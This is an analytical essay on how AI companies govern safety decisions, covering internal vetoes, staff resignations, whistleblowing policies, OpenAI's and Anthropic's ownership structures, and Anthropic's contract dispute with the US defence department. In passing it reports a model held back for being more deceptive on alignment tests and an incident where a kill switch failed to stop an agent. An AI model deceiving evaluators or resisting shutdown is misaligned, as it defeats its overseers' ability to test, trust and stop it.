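Directors can overrule a chief executive, so a safety lead who can reach them can appeal the chief executive's decisions. This access helps only if the safety lead and directors can meet without the chief executive setting the agenda.

Shortly before OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Sutskever told three of the directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever and several of the directors who had removed Altman left the board. Sutskever was able to take his concerns directly to directors, and they acted on what he told them, but they couldn't keep their decision from being reversed.

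Sutskever was a director himself, but a junior researcher with the same worry would have needed a way to report it that didn't go through Altman. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors. It gives Anthropic no marks, which is surprising because the company otherwise does well on such measures.

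### The case against a separate veto

After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and said they wanted more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones, with "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes contrasted this with keeping them "cloistered", but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

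A serious argument for embedding safety staff in this way is that it helps them catch faults early and avoids the incentives that a veto gives a separate reviewer. People will blame the reviewer for an accident but rarely for delaying a useful product, so the reviewer is inclined to refuse, and engineers who expect a refusal may stop sharing their doubts. If one executive answers for both the product and its safety, that executive can't blame another department.

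The best recent evidence for this view is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. So bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when its leaders accept them. The cancellation is weaker evidence of what would happen if Jain wanted to stop a launch and Altman didn't.

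A company can embed most of its safety staff in product teams and still give a few people outside those teams the power to stop a launch. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the extra salaries and handle some arguments.

### What ethics managers do without a veto

Most people responsible for AI ethics in ordinary companies have no veto and must rely on persuasion. Dennis Hirsch and Piers Turner, a law professor and a philosopher at Ohio State University, studied how they do it. Between late 2017 and early 2019, they and their colleagues interviewed 23 managers, from privacy counsel to data ethics officers, at major companies that use AI. They describe the results in *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?*, published in The Conversation.

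The companies knew about the risks, and those that acted did so largely for strategic reasons. They wanted to keep the trust of customers, partners and employees, and to head off or prepare for regulation. So an ethics manager is probably more persuasive when pointing out that a product will embarrass the company or break a coming law, because the company already cares about both. An appeal to fairness alone is more likely to fail, since people disagree about what fairness requires and it can conflict with other principles. One manager tried to turn human rights principles into questions that developers could ask themselves, but gave up after 34 pages.

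The managers made more progress with procedures. Some companies appointed an ethics officer or set up a committee for hard cases. Others had data scientists fill in checklists, consulted academics and former regulators, or assessed a system's likely effects in advance, as in an environmental impact assessment. Hirsch and Turner found some of these arrangements clearly inadequate, and most were still under development. But busy people at least have to stop when they fill in a checklist, and a committee brings disagreements into the open before the product ships.

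The study's 23 interviews took place before ChatGPT and provide little evidence about frontier developers, and managers may flatter their own programmes. Facebook also paid for part of Turner's research. But for a start-up that uses someone else's model, the study is more relevant than anything that happened at OpenAI. Hirsch and Turner mention Amazon's tool for sorting CVs, which learned from a mostly male workforce to reject women. Amazon couldn't fix the tool and scrapped it. The applicant-ranking firm could prepare for the same problem by replacing "treat applicants fairly" with a rule that an update doesn't ship if two applications that differ only in the name get scores more than two points apart.

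Hirsch and Turner were much harsher about OpenAI. Altman had explained that releasing ChatGPT would expose it to kinds of misuse OpenAI hadn't thought of, so that the company could build better tools. They called this treating people as "guinea pigs". Three years later, one of OpenAI's safety leaders made a similar complaint.

### Robinson's resignation

Safety staff who lose these arguments often leave. In one week of February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, to which people confide their health and relationship problems. OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and keep conversations private from advertisers. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had often seen how difficult it is for people to act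 on their values, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that autumn and admitted in The Atlantic on 3 October that resignation announcements had become "something of a cliché". His deserves more attention than most because, in three and a half years, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release.

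Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, is about habits more than rules. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds the problems and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson argued that this makes regular failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. He blamed "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, as quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. He wanted companies to borrow more from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and to develop new science before building much more capable models. He mentioned the Hugging Face break-in and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

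OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. It also said it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. The reply has some substance, since OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. But a late cancellation doesn't really answer Robinson's complaint about how often the company relies on late tests to catch problems.

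Robinson had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his own. His account is also only one person's view of a large company. Still, he had read the evidence behind a dozen launches, and Leike, who worked on a different team, had made much the same complaint two years earlier. Robinson considered staying to fight for a change of culture but decided that the company's pace made it nearly impossible. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside.

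### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

Until May 2024 Robinson would have risked a lot of money by publishing that essay. OpenAI pays employees partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over time. People who left had to sign an agreement with a clause that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the clause existed. OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they broke the agreement, and it had told employees that they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign. Someone with $2 million in vested shares, for example, could have lost all of it for saying that a model was unsafe.

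After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing its exit paperwork, and that former employees who were worried about what they had signed could come to him and he would fix it. This was an odd remedy, because people who wanted to criticise Altman would have to ask him first. And a threat can work without being carried out. Some of Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team insisted on anonymity because they feared for their shares.

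Besides the pressure from contracts, colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team. He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was fit to publish (Fortune, 2024). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking for more transparency and a culture that allows criticism (The Spokesman-Review). The following month, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

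### Whistleblowing policies, company by company

Some AI companies now have written whistleblowing policies, in which they explain how employees can report a danger and promise not to punish them for it. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously, and looked at how each company had treated people who spoke up.

| Company | Policy score (out of 10) | Policy | Treatment of critics |
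|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Public; strong on AI risks, but sets no deadline for answering a report | No known retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | No public policy of its own; Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation | An engineer claims Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against military work; Google disputes this |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Public; promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but no anonymous two-way contact | Fired an executive who had opposed an erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
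| Meta | 4.7 | Available to staff; no exception to confidentiality agreements for safety reports | A former director faces fines of $50,000 each time she disparages the company |
| xAI | 1.0 | No public policy | Insiders leaked a project that recorded employees' faces; no public response |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | No public policy; a code of ethics forbids retaliation | In 2021 Alibaba fired an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
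| Mistral | 0.5 | Says it has a policy but hasn't published it | No known cases |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None found | No known cases |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | None found; skipped these survey questions | No known cases |

The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than the lack of a policy. Google's score depends heavily on its own answers to a survey. The gaps among the leaders are too small to matter much, and how companies treat critics seems more informative. Meta's policy looks reasonable on paper, but the institute thinks the company undermined it by pursuing Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former director in the table, who wrote a critical memoir.

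No company earned any points for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends, or for measuring whether its system works. One measure the institute suggests is an anonymous survey, which would cost almost nothing to run, with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Ryan Beiermeister, the executive OpenAI fired in January 2026, had opposed the erotica feature, but the company gave an unrelated reason. When it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Both explanations may be true, but employees can't check them. A company that wants its staff to believe such explanations could let an outsider review any dismissal of someone who had recently raised a safety concern.

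### Employees acting together

A company can replace one unhappy researcher fairly easily, but not several hundred at once. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

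Rivals rarely agree this broadly, but a letter puts little pressure on a chief executive who signs it. This one asked the government to act and demanded nothing of the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. In a comment beside his signature, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

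Employees became more direct in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation led some of them to press their own executives for a pause. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project, set out to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some employees were already joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Holding a company to its commitments is probably a better use of their influence than another letter, because a commitment gives them something definite to check.

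OpenAI doesn't need anyone's permission to keep its monitors on during tests or to give a safety team the chips it has promised. Altman told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and companies also worried that an agreement to pause together might break competition law. Neither point is a reason to refuse these smaller requests.

The most effective staff revolt at a frontier developer so far was the one that brought Altman back in 2023. It reversed a decision by directors who had complained about his candour, so employees have power but don't always use it in favour of caution. To have as much influence, the Coalition would need a large share of a company's engineers to refuse to work on a model until, for example, the company turned on its monitors, and signing a letter is poor evidence that they would.

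## Writing obligations into ownership and company law

Founders can create some of the outside pressure David Robinson called for if they write an obligation into the documents that determine who owns the company and who elects its directors. A chief executive can abolish a safety team on their own, but needs other people's votes to rewrite those documents.

Founders should write safety obligations into the company's ownership and legal structure early, because they lose votes as they raise money. Suppose a founder begins with every share and sells a fifth of the company in each funding round. The founder holds 51% (0.8³) after three rounds and 41% after four. The other shareholders can then elect directors who replace the founder and cancel an expensive testing programme. The founder can adopt almost any rule without asking anybody before the first round, but investors will probably want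 something in return for agreeing to one afterwards.

### Five devices

| Device | What it does | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder voting shares | Give founders more votes than their stake would | The founders, by outvoting everyone else | Usually nobody without the founders' agreement, until the shares expire |
| Non-profit control | Lets a charity choose the company's directors | The charity's board and the state attorney general | The charity's board, if the attorney general doesn't object |
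| Public benefit corporation status | Requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter sets a higher bar |
| A trust that appoints directors | Lets trustees elect and remove some of the board | The trustees | Whoever the trust agreement names, which may include shareholders |
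| Conditions in a sale contract | Bind a buyer to promises about the business | The sellers, if they are willing to sue | The buyer and sellers together |

Founder voting shares are the most common of these in technology companies. If each of the founder's shares in the example above carried ten votes, 41% of the shares would give the founder 87% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both have extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

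These shares let a founder overrule investors but don't oblige the founder to use that power in any particular way. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Those shareholders wanted more caution, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them.

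Non-profit control does impose a duty, since a charity's directors must pursue its purpose and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. Private individuals have a harder time enforcing that duty. Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI, sued it, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### What company law lets directors do

Directors of an ordinary American company have more freedom than Friedman's doctrine suggests. They can spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. They lose that justification when the careful choice would simply make shareholders poorer.

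Public benefit corporation status can change what directors must consider in a takeover. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and fulfilling their duty to sell to him at a high price. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, the law could have required them to consider more than the price, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

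In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Leo Strine (2025) welcomes the spread of benefit corporations among AI companies. Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies. He likes that directors of a benefit corporation owe a mandatory duty to workers, consumers and society. But he warns that shareholders still hold most of the power over who sits on the board, so directors who take the duty seriously may lose their seats.

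The duty is also hard to enforce. Delaware allows only shareholders to sue over it, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million limit would let far more shareholders sue. Someone injured by an AI system can't use this law unless they also own enough shares. Shareholders who do sue will usually lose if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and reached a decision that a sensible person could defend. A board that discussed a risky model for an afternoon and then released it would very likely meet that standard. The status is therefore more useful for protecting careful directors from investors than for preventing careless decisions.

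Strine suggests several ways to give the duty more force. Employees could elect some of the directors. The board could set up committees to monitor how the company makes its money and whom its products affect, and an internal system for reporting to those committees on how safely the products work. He would also require large private companies to publish the same information on workers, consumers and the environment as listed companies, because a product's effect on the public doesn't depend on whether its maker is listed.

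The founder of the five-person firm that ranks job applicants could make it a public benefit corporation with a short filing, and name fair treatment of applicants as its purpose. This would help if an investor later demanded that the firm drop its fairness tests, but it wouldn't give a rejected applicant any right to sue. A clause in the contract with each employer might do more. For instance, the firm could promise to run the paired test before every update and refund the fee if it skips the test. The employer would then have the right to check that the test was run, and a reason to do so.

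### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders relied on a sale contract. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked that nobody use its technology for military purposes, and that a board including outsiders oversee the safety and ethics of its work. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), which describes the sale, was written with unusual access to Demis Hassabis and the company.

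The safety board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The meeting failed, and the board never became a working check on Google. Musk, who took part, helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google that December. Filling a safety board with the people most interested in AI is a problem for an AI company, because some of them may want to build it themselves.

The sale hadn't given DeepMind a separate legal structure, so the founders spent several years trying to negotiate one, closer to a non-profit. They argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google called off the talks in 2021, and two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, so DeepMind was no longer a separate unit. Google has also taken on military work since.

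The founders kept losing because their bargaining power fell once they sold DeepMind to Google. They became Google's employees and depended on it for computing power and salaries. To enforce a promise, they would have had to sue their employer, or resign and leave the technology behind. A stronger contract would have named the safety board's members, set its meeting schedule and listed the decisions it could block. It could also have let an outsider enforce those terms, or given the founders a right to buy the company back if Google broke them. Google might have refused to buy on such terms, but the founders would have learned that while they could still refuse to sell.

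Even a detailed contract may not be enough to protect a company's mission. When the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's sold itself to Unilever in 2000, the agreement gave an independent board responsibility for its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. Unlike DeepMind's safety board, the independent board had standing to go to court. It sued, failed to get an emergency order to stop the sale, and settled.

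*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Harvard's Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, presents this episode as a warning for AI companies. Fortune, which reported on the paper, counts only three businesses that have ever given the guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI's founders began with a non-profit and added a company for investors later, so they didn't have to win control back from anyone. From 2019 the non-profit's board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

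The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than nine in ten employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered them jobs. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay and work for his replacement.

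Stokel-Walker writes that the exact causes of the dismissal remain contested. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and according to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. The affair is therefore an imperfect test of whether a non-profit board can stop a dangerous model. But a board that wanted to stop one would face the same employees and investors, and would need at least a credible replacement chief executive and a public explanation ready on the first day. The directors of 2023 gave little explanation, which made it much easier to side with Altman.

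### The recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The non-profit would have kept shares and a charitable programme but lost control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had to consider whether this was a proper use of a charity's assets. After talks with both and much public criticism, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

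OpenAI completed the revised conversion that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's power comes from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors, because its stake alone would give it little control.

The attorneys general attached conditions before they agreed not to object. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is considerably stricter than the balancing Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow a release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

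A committee with a legal power to halt a release is a real improvement on the internal reviewers whom OpenAI's executives can overrule. Its weakness is that when the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The conditions call for a second separate director within a year, which still leaves a large overlap. According to Fortune, Fried argues that the restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem. He seems right about the employees and investors who brought Altman back, because the conditions do nothing to stop them from doing it again.

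### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose two legal arrangements that OpenAI lacked in 2023 and added a third when it sold shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, and since 2023 it has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who would elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

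The trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders overrule the trustees. The required majority would rise over the years because the need for commitment would grow "as the company's technology grows more powerful". The trust's own lawyers explained this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), where they also called the arrangement a "modest experiment". Outsiders couldn't check how large the majority had to be. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops looked for the override in the company's charter in early October, found none, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

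Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its November share offering, sets out a new arrangement with five classes of share. Only Class A is for sale to the public. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many shares Anthropic issues. Neither share entitles its holder to any profit. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have a financial value but normally no vote. Employees get Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified subjects.

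The founders had no extra votes before the Class F share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each of the seven owns a fairly small part of the company, so they needed extra votes to stay in control. They decide by majority how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. If they can't agree, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

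### How much power the trust has

The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it doesn't fully control. The trust fills three of the seven seats alone, and shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to Head Topics. To dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, the trustees would therefore need the seventh director to side with them.

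Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's nominating committee limits the trust's power over the board. The company has used the exemption to give a founder, its president Daniela Amodei, a seat on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

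The founders have a second way to get round the trustees, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. They can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This is a clever idea, because it gives the most say to people who have given up some of their own gains. But these people also chose to work for Anthropic and stayed, so they may side with the founders, as OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023.

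The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management either. They can't order a delay, and they can't fire the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. If they think a model is too dangerous, they can advise the company or replace directors and wait for the new ones to act, which is a slow way to stop a launch that is only days away.

Their choice of directors has been fairly conventional. By October they had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies regularly abandon expensive products that fail safety trials. But none of the three specializes in AI, and thezvi describes the trust as a good governance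 body and not an AI safety body.

When most of the founders have left and their special share expires, the trust will become the main power at Anthropic. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile investor would need at least two elections to replace most of the board, even without opposition from the trust. Until the share expires, the safeguard depends mainly on the founders' own judgement, which an independent trust was supposed to check.

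### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt its business and finances, even in the long run, and so make Class A shares worth less, according to The Straits Times. It might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The trust and the founders might also have different interests from other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The trust's and the founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own.

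These warnings leave investors with less to complain about if Anthropic later shelves a profitable model. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's warning allows it to put safety first without promising that it will. In thezvi's reading, the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tried to sound as normal as it could.

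Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also doubted whether people in Silicon Valley, surrounded by others who believe their work helps humanity, would ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Profit is much easier to measure. If one director says releasing a model early will speed up cancer research, and another says waiting will prevent a cyberattack, Anthropic's stated purpose supports both.

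### Has any of this stopped a decision?

These arrangements differ most in whether they have ever stopped owners or executives from doing something they wanted. DeepMind's sale conditions didn't stop Google from refusing it independence. OpenAI's non-profit board removed the chief executive, but he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have overruled the founders. It may never have needed to, or it may have objected in private, but shareholders and the public can't tell which.

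The clearest success came when two attorneys general helped stop OpenAI's leaders from ending non-profit control. The attorneys general had three advantages that DeepMind's founders and OpenAI's old board lacked. They didn't work for the company, they owned no shares in it, and neither its staff nor its investors could remove them. Anthropic's trustees have the first two advantages but not the third.

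Even that success concerned who would control OpenAI rather than what it would build. None of these arrangements has yet publicly blocked an AI model that a company's executives wanted to release.

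## Turning down customers, contracts and data

Ownership determines who can overrule a decision, but most ethical decisions at a company are smaller than a fight for control. For example, a founder may have to decide whether to turn down a customer who wants the product for a purpose the founder dislikes, or an offer of useful data that people never agreed to share.

### How a principle becomes a rule

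A principle such as "treat applicants fairly" rules out few deals, because a salesperson can argue that almost any deal is fair. To turn it into a business rule, a company needs a written limit, a person who applies it to each deal, a way to appeal decisions, and a founder who has accepted the resulting losses in advance.

Suppose a supermarket chain offers the five-person firm that ranks job applicants $80,000 a year, and plans to reject the bottom half without anyone reading their applications. The firm might have a written rule against selling to employers who reject people on the score alone. One employee, who shouldn't be the salesperson because salespeople may earn a commission, checks every new contract against the rule before anyone signs. A salesperson who thinks the employee has misread the rule can appeal to the founder, who answers in writing so that later cases are decided the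 same way. The founder decided before the offer that the firm can afford to lose perhaps a tenth of its sales by following the rule. Without that decision, the firm will probably abandon the rule for its first big customer.

The same procedure works for data. If an employer offers the firm ten years of hiring records, the employee checks whether the applicants agreed to their use in training software. If they didn't, the firm turns down the records and trains its software on less data.

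Whether a company gives up money, time, data or staff for ethical reasons is a good test of whether its principles have any effect, since publishing them requires almost no sacrifice. The test is imperfect because a firm that sorts holiday photographs may never have a customer it should refuse, and any company can describe a deal it was going to drop anyway as a sacrifice.

### What AI start-ups have given up

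Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) applied this test to start-ups in *Ethical AI Development*. Between January and March 2021, they approached 3,790 start-ups around the world, and 225 (6%) replied. The firms had 36 employees on average, though many were much smaller.

The main results cover 160 of these firms, and 93 of them (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. The researchers asked those 93 whether the principles had ever led them to take any of three costly steps.

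| Costly action | Start-ups | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |

The paper puts the share that dismissed someone at 7%. More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these things, while the rest had not yet given anything up for their principles in these ways.

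Bessen, Impink and colleagues' summary of the same survey, in *Ethics and AI Startups*, gives very different figures. It says 30% of firms with principles had dismissed someone and only 9% had turned down business. The 30% can't be right, because it would mean 28 of the 93 firms had dismissed someone, and the paper reports ten. The summary probably swaps the two labels, and a chart in the paper seems to have the same mistake.

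After allowing for size and location, firms that worked with other technology companies to get data were 23 percentage points more likely than other firms to have turned down business, 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology companies pass their norms on to start-ups, or prefer partners who won't embarrass them.

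Firms with experience of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data. The way the questions were set up probably explains part of this difference, since deleting data to comply with the GDPR could itself count as GDPR experience.

The findings on funding are inconsistent. The working paper's abstract links money from institutional investors to having principles, but one of its regressions shows the opposite. The version published in July 2022, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans), leaves the claim out of its abstract.

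Too few firms replied for the survey to show how common costly action is. Founders who care about ethics may be more likely to answer questions about it, and although the researchers adjusted for firms' age and location, they couldn't adjust for founders' interest in ethics. The 37 firms that reported refusing business are about 1% of those approached. The true share is presumably higher by an unknown amount.

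The survey also questioned founders only once, so it can't show whether a technology partner makes a start-up more careful or careful start-ups attract such partners. It relied on founders to judge their own motives, and it didn't measure how much they gave up. A firm that declined a $500 trial counts the same as one that gave up half its revenue. Founders who refused a customer but had no written principles aren't counted.

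### Whether refusing business puts investors off

Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, reported on a larger sample of 376 start-ups, 8% of those approached. The share with principles was almost the same, at 59%. Start-ups with principles didn't raise more money than the others, but those that took actions such as dropping data or turning down business did. This should reassure founders who fear that a refusal will scare investors away. But the refusals may not have attracted the investment, because a start-up with plenty of customers can afford to refuse one and would appeal to investors anyway.

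In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for start-ups and their investors, and dozens of venture capital firms signed up. Because signing costs little, an investor's pledge, like a founder's, should be judged by whether they give up money to keep it. An investor might do so by passing up a profitable deal or accepting slower growth from a start-up that turned a customer away. A founder can find out how serious an investor is by asking for a clause in the investment agreement that lets the start-up refuse customers under its written limit without the board's approval.

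### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 three frontier developers responded to nearly the same request from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose, without extra restrictions from the supplier. In January its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put that wording into every contract for AI services.

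The best record of Anthropic's negotiation is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for this customer, allowing Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not to carry out lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions, the company kept those two bans and gave up most of the others.

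Anthropic had different reasons for each. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection could lapse as models improve, and Dario Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", as quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. Better models would worsen the problem Anthropic raised about surveillance, which was that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

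Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

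Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. By then everyone accepted that it had no such access. Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism of the government. According to National Law Review's *National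 Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority, and any one of the three grounds would have been enough.

Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that the law in Lin's case required a bad motive but held that the law before them didn't. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

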